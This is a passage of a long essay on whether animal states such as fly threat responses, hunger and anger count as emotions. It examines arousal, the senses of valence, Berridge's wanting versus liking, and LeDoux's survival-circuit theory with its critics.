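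The direction in which a fly moves is more informative than its speed. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* (Tsuji et al., 2023) compared how calm and threatened flies respond to the same visual object. According to IRCN (2023), a research institute at the University of Tokyo, calm flies did not change their behaviour, while threatened flies ran away from the object. Generic arousal does not by itself explain the direction they ran, though it might if it amplified an existing aversion too weak to show in calm flies.

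Evidence that the state is both negative and specific to danger would justify the word "fear". Experimenters could test whether flies learn to avoid an otherwise neutral place where the shadows appear. They could also replace the shadows with something equally rousing but harmless, such as the scent of a mate. If flies were just as slow to return to food after the harmless stimulus, "arousal" would be the better name. If they were not, but a different kind of threat did slow them as much, "fear" would be easier to defend, at least as a name for a functional state.

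### Startle and the roaming worm

Startle is a quick reaction to something sudden. Although it is called a reflex, its place among the emotions is not settled. In 2014 Anderson and Adolphs used a horse's startle to illustrate scalability, one of their emotion primitives. They quoted Darwin, who admired the "gradation" from a mere glance at an unexpected object to a violent jump. In 2026 Adolphs excluded startle from the emotions because it is "not sufficiently differentiated".

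He does not explain the phrase at length, but he presumably means that startle varies too little from one situation to another. A slammed door and a pouncing cat can produce much the same jump, while fear, anger and disgust prepare an animal for different problems. This is a sensible reason to exclude startle, but it isn't one of the original four criteria. Generalization even counts in startle's favour, because many different stimuli can produce it.

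Persistence gives a better reason to exclude an isolated startle, which ends quickly, but it does not exclude the state that builds up when startling events repeat, as in the air-puff experiment. The reaction to one puff may be close to a reflex, while the effect of six puffs looks more like arousal. Slow-acting chemical messengers or feedback among neurons can keep a state going after its trigger has ended.

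The worm *C. elegans*, which has lasting bouts of roaming and of staying put ("dwelling"), is borderline for a different reason. Activating one group of its neurons with light produces a long bout of roaming, so the behaviour has an identifiable internal cause. Researchers have also found chemical messengers that push the worm towards one state or the other.

Roaming and dwelling differ in how much ground the worm covers, and a worm might have good or bad reasons for either. Darwin's principle of antithesis might suggest that they differ in valence because they are opposites, but opposites can just as easily be the two ends of an activity scale. The case for scalability is also weak, because the worm's bouts look more like a switch between two modes than a graded state.

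### Separating arousal from valence

A simple model shows what an experimenter should look for. Let *w* be a calm animal's tendency to approach a cue, with negative numbers for avoidance. Suppose that arousal multiplies this tendency by a factor *g*, and that a bad state subtracts an amount *b* from the result:

*R* = *gw* − *b*.

If an event only raises arousal, *g* increases and *b* stays at zero, so the animal approaches good cues more strongly and avoids bad cues more strongly. If the event produces a bad state without changing arousal, responses to both kinds of cue shift towards avoidance. The most useful cue is one that a calm animal neither approaches nor avoids. Its *w* is zero, so raising *g* has no effect on the response, and any shift must come from *b*. A good event should make *b* negative and shift the response to that cue towards approach.

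Real animals may not follow this equation, but it explains why the stressed bumblebees described earlier are better evidence than hyperactive flies. Greater activity alone would not have turned the bees away from the high-reward chamber, provided the in-between colour was neutral for calm bees. The comparison still lacks a good event that makes bees choose the high-reward chamber more often.

Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, tried to measure valence and arousal separately. They tracked single flies for 10 minutes each in round arenas one centimetre across. They took the distance walked as a sign of arousal, and they took closeness to the wall as a sign of negative valence because anxious rodents also keep to the walls. The two measures were at most weakly correlated in undisturbed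 flies.

Some of their results come close to the required comparison. A series of electric shocks made flies walk more and keep closer to the wall. When the flies received the same shocks the next day, they again moved towards the wall but did not walk more than before. Males that females had rejected also walked more and kept closer to the wall. After these males mated, they walked even more but moved back towards the centre. A bad event and a good one therefore both increased walking but had opposite effects on wall-following. Manipulating neurons sometimes changed only one measure. For example, silencing a group of dopamine neurons involved in reward increased wall-following without affecting the distance walked.

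The two measures are hard to interpret. A fly may follow a wall partly to explore it. A reviewer for the journal *eLife* objected that hunger, exhaustion and sex drive could all change how far a fly walks. The paper also contradicts itself about diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety in people. The main text reports that diazepam decreased wall-following, but a figure legend reports an increase. Because mating always came after rejection, the "good" result may partly be recovery from the effects of rejection.

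Matching the total distance walked would not be enough, either. *Neural Circuits Underlying Behavioral Flexibility* notes that flies walking slowly when a threat appears are more likely to freeze than flee, so experimenters also need to match activity just before the test. The kind of movement matters too. In *Avoidance engages dopaminergic punishment in Drosophila*, researchers used light to make flies walk backwards while they smelled an odour, and the flies formed an aversive memory of the odour without any other punishment. If an experimenter paired an odour with a rousing event, flies could form the same kind of memory just because the event made them back away.

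A study with all these controls could show that a state is more than arousal, but not that it is an emotion rather than a drive, because hunger could pass the same test. When Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues starved flies for two days, the flies walked more and kept closer to the wall, as they did after electric shocks.

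## What valence means: approach, reinforcement or pleasantness

Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues treated wall-following as a sign of negative valence, and by that measure starvation and electric shocks both put flies in a negative state. "Negative" could mean that the fly is avoiding the open centre of the arena, that it is in a state it would work to end, or that it feels bad. Wall-following is mainly evidence that the fly is avoiding the centre.

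Researchers who study human emotion disagree about the word too. Walle and Dukes (2023), in *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence*, surveyed 175 people, most of them recruited through journals and societies for emotion research. When they had to choose one of five descriptions of valence, 79% chose "a subjective feeling of good or bad". But when the same people rated each description out of 100, "a tendency to approach or avoid a stimulus or event" averaged about 40, as did a description based on whether something helps or hinders a goal.

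The majority's definition is awkward for Anderson and Adolphs, who wanted to identify emotions without asking what an animal feels. They need a definition of valence that experimenters can apply to a fly and that is narrow enough to exclude some states.

### Measuring the different senses

The confusion is partly historical. *Appraising Valence* (Colombetti, 2005) traces the psychological term to the 1930s, when translators used it for the German psychologist Kurt Lewin's word *Aufforderungscharakter*, the power of an object to invite or repel an action. In this sense, valence was a property of the object, such as a cake or a snake, rather than of the person looking at it. In 1959 the animal psychologist Theodore Schneirla used the word for the direction of behaviour. Many researchers now use it for how good or bad an emotion feels.

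If valence means the direction of behaviour, a state is positive when it moves an animal towards something and negative when it moves the animal away. An experimenter can measure that movement with a camera.

If valence means reinforcing value, a state is positive when the animal will work to obtain or prolong it, and negative when the animal will work to end or avoid it. The lever and place-preference tests of hunger measured valence in this sense.

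An experience has hedonic valence if it feels pleasant or unpleasant (Barlassina, *Valence*). People can rate how they feel, but researchers studying other animals have to rely on indirect signs, such as facial reactions to a taste.

Anderson and Adolphs used more than one of these senses of valence in 2014. Besides approach and withdrawal, they cited an experiment in which male flies came to prefer a place with an odour they had smelled while mating, and took this to imply that mating produces "a rewarding internal state". The flies' preference is evidence that mating is reinforcing, which is a stronger claim than that the male moves towards the female.

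### Opposite behaviours

Darwin's principle of antithesis seems to offer a way to identify valence from behaviour alone. Darwin illustrated it with dogs, which stand stiff and upright when hostile but sink down and wriggle when affectionate. Anderson and Adolphs turned the principle into a practical test, suggesting that researchers look for pairs of opposite behaviours as a sign of emotional expression.

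The test can identify a pair of opposite states without showing which one is positive, or whether either is. Lobsters took up a dominant posture when injected with serotonin and a subordinate one when injected with octopamine, another chemical messenger. The postures are opposites, but they don't show whether a lobster prefers one state to the other.

Fear and disgust are a harder case because their expressions are opposites but both emotions are unpleasant. The expression of fear takes in information about danger, while that of disgust shuts out bad tastes and smells. Anderson and Adolphs raised this example themselves and conceded that some opposites are not at the two ends of a positive–negative scale, and that the psychological dimension behind antithesis "remains to be fully understood".

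Emotions can also differ in valence without looking different. *On the Importance of Both Dimensional and Discrete Models of Emotion* (Harmon-Jones, Harmon-Jones and Summerell, 2017) describes a study in which people rated photographs of facial expressions. Ratings of determination and anger had a correlation of 0.92, although people generally find determination pleasant and anger unpleasant. Antithesis is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a difference in hedonic valence.

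Thinking in opposites also encourages researchers to put valence on a single scale, where a more positive state must be less negative. Lewin had already described a child who wants to climb a tree but is afraid to. Some psychologists now measure positive and negative affect separately, which allows for mixed states such as nostalgia.

### Bacteria and the direction of movement

The bacterium *E. coli* has no nervous system, but it can find food. According to *Competitive Coherence Generates Qualia in Bacteria and Other Living Systems*, it swims continuously while the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising. When the concentration stops rising, the bacterium tumbles and sets off in a new direction. Over many runs and tumbles, it moves toward higher concentrations.

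If valence is the direction of behaviour, bacteria have it, and some researchers accept this conclusion. The psychologist Eliza Bliss-Moreau, quoted in a commentary on *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, argued that bacteria "can use signals about affective value" because they move towards food and away from acid. *Valuing what happens* (2021) likewise proposes a framework for studying valence in any organism, with or without neurons. *Competitive Coherence* goes much further and suggests, only as a conceivable possibility, that pleasure accompanies swimming and pain accompanies tumbling.

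A very simple mechanism can produce approach or avoidance. *Reverse Engineering of Bacterial Chemotaxis Pathway via Frequency Domain Analysis* describes a design for a three-molecule pathway that would make a bacterium swim towards a chemical. The chemical activates one molecule, which suppresses a signal inside the cell and also produces another molecule that gradually restores the signal. If the two molecules swap their effects on the signal, the bacterium swims away instead. Because this swap is enough to reverse the direction, approach or avoidance is a weak basis for calling a state an emotion.

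Anderson and Adolphs could fairly reply that valence was never supposed to identify emotions by itself, since a bacterium would also have to meet the other criteria. But valence was the criterion that excluded generalized arousal. If direction is enough for valence, arousal counts as positive when an aroused animal runs faster towards food and negative when it runs faster away from a predator.

The behavioural sense also excludes states that it ought to include. A frightened animal may flee, but it may also fight or freeze. Hunger does not always lead to approach either. *The Emotional Mind*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that a hungry *C. elegans* worm starts a random search, which is as likely to take it away from any particular piece of food as towards it. The psychologist Richard Davidson, who defined positive emotions by approach, admitted that contentment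 did not fit his model.

### Anger and hunger

Most people find anger unpleasant, but it often makes them confront whatever provoked it. Harmon-Jones and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacking rats crossed an electrified grid to reach another rat, while rats fighting in self-defence would not. If approach makes a state positive, the attacking rats were in a positive state. Most theorists who call anger negative are not defining valence that way.

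Counting attack as a negative direction assumes the judgement of good and bad that direction was supposed to provide. Schneirla counted it this way, grouping aggression with withdrawal and escape, and other psychologists have distinguished moving "against" something from moving towards it. But an attacking rat and a fleeing rat move in opposite directions, and they are alike in that each is responding to something bad.

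Direction is also hard to define once an animal can pursue a goal indirectly. Lewin observed that a child who walks away from a toy to fetch a tool is still approaching the toy, because the child's goal is still to get it. Colombetti gives the example of someone who avoids a colleague she is angry with but spreads gossip about her until the colleague loses her job. An observer can recognise this as approach only by knowing what the angry person is trying to achieve.

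Anger also doesn't always produce approach. Harmon-Jones and colleagues describe a study that provoked people and measured activity in the left frontal cortex, an indirect measure of approach motivation. Activity rose more on the left than on the right when people thought they could do something about the provocation, but not when they thought they could do nothing. Both groups reported equal anger.

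A more basic problem with defining valence by approach or avoidance is that an object and the animal's state can have opposite valences. A hungry mouse approaches food, but mice also learn to avoid cues paired with hunger. Lewin originally used the term for the attraction of an object, whereas the valence criterion concerns the animal's state.

### Wanting without liking

Reinforcing value and pleasantness may seem harder to separate, since animals usually work for things they enjoy. In the 1980s many neuroscientists, including Kent Berridge, thought dopamine explained both by producing the pleasure of a reward. Berridge's own experiments later changed his mind.

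The experiments relied on facial reactions to taste. Human infants lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats react in similar ways. Experimenters can deliver the liquid straight into a rat's mouth through a tube. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains that this matters because most other tests require the animal to approach the food and choose to eat it, so they measure motivation as well as enjoyment.

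*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes how Berridge's group injected rats with a toxin that destroyed nearly all the dopamine connections to the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions involved in reward. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine there never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet they showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment when a sweet solution entered their mouths.

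These reactions could still change, so they were not just a fixed reflex that had survived the damage. After the rats learned to associate the sweet taste with illness, they gaped at it instead. A drug that makes food more palatable also increased their positive reactions to a different sweet taste. The rats could still evaluate a taste, but they did nothing to obtain it.

Berridge also found the reverse pattern. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes stimulating the dopamine system in rats with an electrode. The rats ate eagerly, but their facial reactions to sweetness did not become more positive. Berridge calls the motivational process "wanting" and the hedonic process "liking", with quotation marks because he thinks either can occur unconsciously.

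Another of his group's experiments shows how quickly wanting can change. Rats learned that when a lever appeared, they would receive a squirt of water three times as salty as the ocean. They shrank from the lever. The experimenters then used drugs to make the rats short of sodium, a condition they had never experienced. The next time the lever appeared, the rats jumped on it and nibbled it. They had not yet tasted the salt water in this condition, so they could not have learned to want it by finding it pleasant.

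Some evidence suggests that dopamine does affect liking. *Dopamine, activation of ingestion and evaluation of response efficacy* reviews studies in which blocking dopamine receptors made animals lick sugar solution in shorter bursts, much as they do when the solution is diluted. If burst length measures pleasure, the drug reduced pleasure. Berridge's side replies that licking, unlike a reaction to liquid already in the mouth, depends on the motivation to drink. That is plausible, but the case that dopamine doesn't affect liking in rats then depends heavily on facial reactions being a purer measure of liking than licking is.

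Studies of people make that dependence less worrying. Robinson and Berridge report that patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes, even when they were apathetic about rewards. In a study by Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a very small dose and another for salt water. They pressed the cocaine button more often while insisting that both were placebos, so the dose reinforced their choice without giving them any pleasure they could report.

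Felt pleasure can still reinforce a choice. Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, examined this in people who repeatedly chose between images that won or lost them money. Their basic model assumes that a person's estimate *Q* of an option's value changes after each outcome according to

*Q*ₙₑₓₜ = *Q* + α(*r* − *Q*),

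where *r* is the reward received and α sets how fast the person learns. A better outcome than expected raises *Q* and makes the person more likely to choose that option again. Parr and colleagues then tested whether the money was the whole story. In each of three tasks, people preferred options that had made them feel better, over and above their preference for options that had paid more. Pleasantness and external reward therefore each influenced choice, and neither could stand in for the other.

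### Can hedonic valence do without feeling?

If hedonic valence requires conscious pleasure or displeasure, the criterion brings back the feelings that Anderson and Adolphs wanted to set aside. Berridge, however, argues that liking can occur without being felt. As evidence for unfelt affective reactions, he cites an experiment in which thirsty people were shown happy or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The happy faces made participants pour and drink more of a fruit drink and offer more money for it, while the angry faces had the opposite effect. Participants' ratings of their own mood did not change.

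This is good evidence that an unfelt reaction can be positive or negative. It is weaker evidence for unfelt pleasure, because under Berridge's own distinction between wanting and liking, pouring a drink and offering to pay for it are measures of wanting.

In *On Valence*, Carruthers (2023) defines valence without relying on feeling, arguing that it is a representation of how good or bad something is for the organism. Barlassina and a co-author defend the rival view that valence is a command, roughly "more of this!" or "less of this!", directed at the experience itself. Carruthers holds that valence need not be conscious, because it can attach to an unconscious state and help determine whether that state becomes conscious. He also separates valence from action tendencies. On his account, seeing a bear produces both the badness of fear and the urge to run, but neither causes the other, at least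 at first.

Researchers have not settled whether valence and consciousness are separate. Mikhalevich (2025) argues in *Consciousness at sea* that the answer depends partly on how biologists decide what counts as one trait. If the two are separate traits, natural selection may have favoured valence and produced consciousness only as a by-product.

Even if Carruthers is right, his account does not help to distinguish emotions from drives, because he attributes valence to all affective states, including hunger, thirst, pain and tiredness as well as fear and joy. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science similarly describes pleasantness or unpleasantness as the feature that unites emotions with moods and other affective states. It treats hunger, tiredness and pain as borderline cases of emotion, although no one doubts that they can be unpleasant. Hedonic valence may be a good mark of affect,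 but a feature shared by all affective states cannot distinguish emotions from the rest.

### Reinforcing value as a compromise

The table compares how the hard cases fare. "Liking without wanting" refers to the rats that had lost their dopamine.

| State | Direction of behaviour | Reinforcing value | Hedonic valence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Positive | Not shown | Not shown |
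| Anger | Usually positive | Unclear | Usually negative |
| Hunger | Positive, towards food | Negative in most tests | Negative when strong |
| Wanting without liking | Positive | Positive | None |
| Liking without wanting | None | None | Positive |

Defining valence as reinforcing value avoids the worst problems of defining it as pleasantness, which requires an animal to report feelings, or as approach, which an animal can show just by swimming up a gradient. The philosopher and neuroscientist Edmund Rolls has based a theory of emotion on reinforcers.

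Experiments on fly larvae show why learning is more informative than movement. *The impact of odor–reward memory on chemotaxis in larval Drosophila* compares larvae's inborn attraction to odours with the attraction they acquire when an odour accompanies sugar. The larvae run and turn in similar ways in both cases. But if sugar is already present during the test, so that they don't need to search for it, the learned attraction disappears while the inborn attraction largely persists. Learned approach is therefore sensitive to what the animal stands to gain, which the larvae's paths alone would not reveal.

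However, a test of reinforcing value has to target the state itself, not what the state makes attractive. The rats crossed the electrified grid for a chance to attack, which does not show that they would have crossed it to be angry. To test that, an experimenter would have to let a rat switch the anger on or off.

In experiments from the 1960s, rats worked to turn on electrodes in the hypothalamus that also made them start eating or drinking when the experimenters controlled the current. If hunger is a purely unpleasant drive, the rats should have worked to turn the current off. Berridge concludes that hunger acts mainly by making food more attractive, and that its unpleasantness may prove separable from its power to motivate. He suspects the same is true of thirst. Both drives would still meet the valence criterion, which does not require a state to be always positive or always negative.

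The compromise also fails to track pleasure reliably. A rat without dopamine appears to enjoy sugar but will not work for it, so a test based on work would not detect anything positive in its state. The cocaine users showed the opposite pattern, working for something that gave them no pleasure they could detect. Both results will trouble anyone who thinks that emotions matter because they are good or bad for the individual who has them.

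Requiring direction, reinforcing value and pleasantness to agree would exclude hunger, but it would also exclude anger, which is on almost every list of emotions. Both states are unpleasant even though they drive an animal towards something, whether food or the target of its anger.

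## LeDoux's separation of survival circuits from emotions

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux considers an emotion to be a conscious experience. In his view, the states that experimenters switch on in mice help the animals survive but are not emotions, whether the mice respond by freezing or by eating. The brain needs other circuits to produce an emotion. LeDoux therefore does not need a definition of valence that includes anger and excludes hunger.

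LeDoux's research had encouraged the usage he now rejects. In the 1980s he began studying how rats learn to freeze at a tone that predicts a shock, and the amygdala became widely known as the brain's "fear center". He told Horgan in *Brain Explorer Rethinks Consciousness* (2026) that he had always thought the amygdala controlled such behaviour unconsciously, but that others did not separate the behaviour from the feeling. In *Putting the "mental" back in "mental disorders"*, Taschereau-Dumouchel, Michel, LeDoux and colleagues (2022) say the confusion arose partly because many researchers assumed that "fear" meant an amygdala state without any feeling, but used the word in its everyday sense when they explained what their animal work meant for anxious patients.

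### What a survival circuit does

In *Rethinking the Emotional Brain*, LeDoux (2012) proposed a different vocabulary, based on survival circuits. A survival circuit detects signs of a particular kind of challenge or opportunity, then controls behaviour and bodily changes that help the animal deal with it. His list includes at least circuits for defence, energy and nutrition, fluid balance, body temperature and reproduction, so it groups feeding and drinking with defence against predators.

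LeDoux gives anger no survival circuit of its own, because he assigns different forms of aggression to different circuits. An animal that fights to protect itself uses its defence circuitry, one that fights a rival for a mate uses its reproductive circuitry, and one that hunts uses its feeding circuitry. This might explain why attacking rats, but not rats fighting in self-defence, crossed the electrified grid described earlier. Joy has no circuit of its own either. LeDoux attributes the behaviour that researchers take as a sign of joy to the circuits for feeding, drinking, sex and warmth.

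LeDoux describes the defence circuit in the most detail. In rodents, the smell of a predator activates part of the amygdala, which sends signals to the ventromedial hypothalamus. From there, signals travel through another part of the hypothalamus to the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region that directs the defensive response. Kunwar and colleagues later used light to stimulate neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus, which in LeDoux's terms switched on part of a defensive survival circuit.

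Animals respond to some triggers innately and learn to respond to others. LeDoux cites evidence that learned triggers can drive feeding as well as fear responses, which narrows what had seemed an important difference between hunger and fear. A tone that has been paired with food can make rats eat even when they are full, by activating parts of the hypothalamus that manage energy. The tone may only make food more attractive, without producing hunger, but it still triggers eating in roughly the way a tone paired with shock triggers freezing.

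LeDoux does allow for one difference between defence and the other functions. A threat can trigger a response immediately, whereas a hungry animal with no food in front of it has to look for some. But he describes the end of an episode in the same way for each circuit, with the animal eating, drinking, mating or reaching safety. That counts against treating satisfaction of a need as unique to drives.

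### A state of the whole animal

An active survival circuit changes much of the brain and body, producing what LeDoux calls a "global organismic state". This state combines generalized arousal and a more general motivation to pursue goals with activity specific to that circuit.

When an animal detects a threat, for example, signals from its amygdala make other neurons release chemical messengers such as noradrenaline and dopamine across the brain, and make the adrenal glands release hormones into the blood. The chemical messengers make sensory areas and the defence circuit itself more responsive, so a continuing threat keeps driving the circuit. The hormones act more slowly and can prolong the resulting state. The animal pays more attention to signs of danger, recalls relevant memories and becomes more likely to use defensive actions it has learned. It also eats less, although a hungry enough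 animal will eventually risk leaving safety to find food.

Arousal alone would not explain how selective these states are. When a hungry rat is pressing a bar for food, a tone that has signalled food makes it press more. A tone that has signalled water has a smaller effect, and one that has signalled shock makes it press less.

In 2012 LeDoux complained that nobody could measure a global organismic state across the brain in enough detail. Allen and colleagues later made brain-wide recordings of one such state, thirst, that come close to what he was asking for.

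LeDoux also thought that insects might have such states. He suggested that chemical messengers like dopamine might coordinate them, and cited Lebestky and colleagues' air-puff study, which Anderson and Adolphs later used as an example of emotion.

### What follows for the four criteria

LeDoux's article predates the four criteria, so it does not assess them. But a global organismic state, as he describes it, appears to meet all four. The responses vary in intensity, and the stimuli that trigger them attract or repel the animal. Hormones can make the state outlast its trigger. Many innate and learned stimuli can produce it, and it has effects throughout the brain and body.

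Together with his view of emotion, this gives an argument against using the criteria to identify emotions:

1. An emotion is a conscious feeling.
2. A survival state can occur without the matching feeling, and the feeling can occur without that survival state.
3. The four criteria identify survival states.

Therefore an animal that meets the four criteria has not thereby shown that it has an emotion.

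On this view, hunger and the defensive state in Kunwar and colleagues' mice both meet the criteria because they are survival states, so hunger is no longer an exception.

Anderson and Adolphs would reject the first premise, since they count feeling as one of an emotion's consequences. LeDoux once held a similar view, using "emotion" for an unconscious brain state and "feeling" for the experience that could arise from it. LeDoux (2015) explains in *Feelings* that he dropped this distinction because people use the two words interchangeably, so separating them causes confusion. He also came to think that the behaviour was too ancient to call emotional. Even the bacteria in a person's gut have to detect danger, take in nutrients and balance their fluids, and he concluded that these functions "are not emotional functions at all".

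The second premise means that survival circuits and feelings do not match one to one. LeDoux and Brown (2017), in *A higher-order theory of emotional consciousness*, point out that people can fear starving, dying of thirst or freezing to death. Signals from the circuits for energy, fluid balance and temperature can contribute to these fears. Fear of death in the abstract may involve no survival circuit. These are everyday examples, and LeDoux and Brown do not present recordings to show that the defence circuit is inactive in such cases. They have better evidence for the other half of the premise, that the defence circuit can be active without fear.

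### Evidence that the circuit and the feeling can separate

People's reports of fear correlate poorly with their behaviour and bodily responses, which LeDoux and Brown would not expect if one circuit produced them all. They also cite experiments that presented threatening images in ways that kept participants from consciously seeing them. The images activated the amygdala and produced bodily responses, but the participants reported no fear, even when asked to examine their experience carefully.

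Patients with brain damage provide further evidence. People with blindsight cannot consciously see part of their visual field because of damage to the visual cortex, but they can still respond to objects there. Threats in that area activate the amygdala and cause bodily responses, yet the patients report no fear. Damage to the amygdala weakens bodily responses to threats but leaves people able to feel fear.

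This is good evidence that amygdala activity and reported fear can occur separately. It is weaker evidence about the whole defence circuit, because LeDoux's account of that circuit also includes the hypothalamus and the midbrain, which may be intact in someone with a damaged amygdala. The evidence is also almost entirely about fear, and LeDoux and Brown acknowledge that their conclusions may not apply equally to all emotions.

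Panksepp thought instead that circuits deep in the brain produce raw feelings by themselves, and that people need the cortex only to reflect on them. If so, a person could feel something like fear without being able to report it. LeDoux and Brown object that such an experience would be hard to confirm or refute. That is a good reason not to build a science on it, but it doesn't show that the experience is absent.

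None of this evidence supports the first premise. Anderson and Adolphs can accept that a brain state may occur without the feeling it usually causes and still call that state an emotion.

### How the brain makes a feeling

LeDoux and Brown explain feelings with a version of higher-order theory, according to which a mental state becomes conscious when the brain forms a further representation of it. Suppose someone sees a snake at her feet. Her visual cortex represents the snake, and her brain retrieves the information that snakes can be dangerous from memory. The brain combines this information in working memory, where it remains unconscious at first. A further representation of it makes her aware of the danger.

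To be afraid, she must also be aware that the danger is to *her*. LeDoux and Brown therefore require the representation to include information about the self, which they understand as a set of autobiographical memories. The representation also draws on a "fear schema", her stored knowledge of what danger is like, how the body reacts to it and how she tends to cope. The defence circuit contributes by raising her arousal and heart rate, which she may recognise as signs of fear.

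LeDoux and Brown conclude from this account that an emotion can never be unconscious and that people cannot be mistaken about which emotion they are feeling. Other animals might be aware of danger, but LeDoux and Brown would not call their state an emotion if they lack this kind of self-awareness. The account can be tested, because it implies that damage to the defence circuit should dull fear without eliminating it.

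### Can feelings separate fear from hunger?

Adolphs and Andler argue that nobody who starts from feelings has found a principled way to separate emotions from hunger and pain, which also feel good or bad and motivate behaviour. Saying that emotions simply feel different is ad hoc unless someone can say what the difference is. Pointing to something else that accompanies emotional feelings would not help, because that other thing, rather than the feelings, would then distinguish emotions from hunger and pain.

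LeDoux and Brown's account of fear is vulnerable to this objection because hunger seems to have the same ingredients. A hungry person has an active feeding circuit, knows that she is the one who is hungry and has stored knowledge about what hunger is like. LeDoux's 2015 essay adds to the problem by using "emotion" for what people experience when their survival is "challenged or enhanced". Lack of food challenges survival, so felt hunger would seem to qualify as an emotion. He could accept that result, as Craig does, but he would then have separated conscious states from unconscious ones rather than emotions from drives.

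LeDoux's best answer may be that fear involves interpreting a situation as dangerous. Someone who has skipped lunch can feel hungry without expecting harm, while someone lost in the mountains without food may feel equally hungry and also fear starving. Activity in the feeding circuit contributes to both the hunger and the fear, but only the fear involves a judgement that one is in danger.

LeDoux's account does distinguish hunger from fear, but through an interpretation of the situation, as expected from Adolphs and Andler's argument. If the interpretation is what distinguishes them, LeDoux needs a further reason to insist that the interpretation must be conscious.

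The Transmitter's *Why emotion research is stuck*, an essay by a neuroscientist who works on rodents, proposes studying the interpretation without settling whether it is conscious. In sensory preconditioning, an animal first learns that two neutral stimuli go together. It later learns that one of them predicts something unpleasant, and it then responds to the other as a threat too, though the other has never preceded anything unpleasant. The animal must have combined two things it learned separately. In rodents, this ability depends on a representation in the medial prefrontal cortex, which coordinates simpler associations in the amygdala.

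That is a more demanding test than freezing at a tone that has come before a shock. It still would not exclude hunger, because the task also works when one stimulus acquires a positive value. A rat could presumably infer that a sound means food, just as it infers that a sound means danger.

### Later versions of the theory

LeDoux has revised his account of consciousness but still separates survival circuits from emotions. In 2021 he returned to a distinction he and Brown had drawn between awareness of danger and awareness of oneself as the one in danger. According to a summary in *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State*, he held that every emotion requires this self-awareness, but not every self-aware state is an emotion. The presence of self-awareness therefore doesn't show whether felt hunger is an emotion.

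In *As soon as there was life, there was danger*, LeDoux (2022) restated the evolutionary claim that humans inherited a defensive survival circuit from other mammals, not a fear circuit. He argued that the ability to detect and respond to danger may be older than nervous systems, and that fear itself comes from cognitive circuits in the cortex.

LeDoux changed his view more in his 2023 book, *The Four Realms of Existence*. He told Horgan that while writing it he began to see the self as an unnecessary construct. This is hard to reconcile with his and Brown's earlier slogan, "no self, no emotion". He could probably still hold that emotion requires autobiographical memory, since that is how he and Brown had defined the self.

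The book also proposes that the brain uses at least two models of a situation. A pre-conscious model starts speech and goal-directed action and supplies information to a second, conscious model. LeDoux thinks this may explain why people's words, actions and experiences do not always agree. But if speech comes from the pre-conscious model, a person's report that she feels no fear is less direct evidence of her experience than the 2017 argument assumed.

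A review of the book *The Four Realms of Existence: A New Theory of Being Human* also questions why LeDoux treats consciousness as a realm separate from cognition. If a state becomes conscious only because the brain represents it again, consciousness could be just a further kind of cognition.

### Which disagreements are about words

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino thinks much of the dispute over survival circuits is about labels. *Are LeDoux's survival circuits basic emotions under a different name?* (Scarantino, 2018) uses "basic fear" for what LeDoux calls an activated defensive state, and "the feeling of fear" for what LeDoux calls fear. Both men think that different circuits produce the behaviour and the feeling, and both are sympathetic to higher-order theories of consciousness. But LeDoux thinks a theory of emotion should mainly explain feelings, while Scarantino thinks it should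 explain how emotions motivate behaviour.

LeDoux defends his usage partly by appealing to ordinary language. Scarantino replies that ordinary language supports both of their usages. People describe emotions as feelings, but they also say that Tom shot the bear because he was afraid, which treats fear as a cause of behaviour. Scientists can also revise everyday categories, as astronomers did when they stopped counting Pluto as a planet. Scarantino adds that most emotion researchers no longer equate emotions with feelings, so LeDoux's usage could create the misunderstandings it is meant to prevent. LeDoux told Horgan that his 2012 proposal was new to him mainly in its terminology.

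Scarantino's relabelling is reasonable for defence, but it raises the problem of hunger again. He suggests only that *some* survival circuits might be basic emotions, so he needs a way to tell which ones are. He describes basic emotions as evolved programs that prioritize certain kinds of action in response to a challenge, and the feeding circuit seems to fit that description. He also treats basic emotions as clusters of properties, none of which is required, so he cannot exclude hunger just by naming one feature it lacks.

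Other disagreements depend on facts about the brain, such as whether the global organismic state causes behaviour or merely accompanies it. Scarantino notes that LeDoux is more hesitant than he is to call it a cause. The answer also matters to Anderson and Adolphs, because they define an emotion as a cause of several outputs.

LeDoux also argues that drugs that change animals' defensive behaviour may ease a patient's bodily symptoms but will not effectively relieve the feeling of fear. The psychologists Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington responded that his emphasis on subjective experience would take psychiatry back to the dark ages. Clinical trials could test LeDoux's claim by measuring feelings separately from avoidance and bodily symptoms.

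### Do survival circuits exist?

Barrett and Finlay question the view, shared by LeDoux and Scarantino, that dedicated circuits trigger survival behaviour. In *Concepts, goals and the control of survival-related behaviors* (2018), they argue that the brain assembles each action from many groups of neurons to suit the situation, and that different groups can produce the same action. Laboratory animals appear to have fixed responses partly because they are tested in empty boxes that give them few choices.

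Their main example is the larval zebrafish, about 5 millimetres long. When something looms over it, a pair of large neurons can help it flip away in less than 24 milliseconds. If the fish has another 50 milliseconds, these neurons play a smaller part and its direction of escape is harder to predict. With up to 200 milliseconds, the fish can take hiding places into account, using neurons throughout its brain. Even a very simple vertebrate therefore does not rely on one fixed escape circuit.

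Kunwar and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with this account, since activating one small group of neurons produced several defensive behaviours and a hormonal response. However, artificially stimulating a group of neurons may start a defensive state even if those neurons don't usually cause defence in the wild. Recordings from animals facing real threats in varied surroundings would be more informative.

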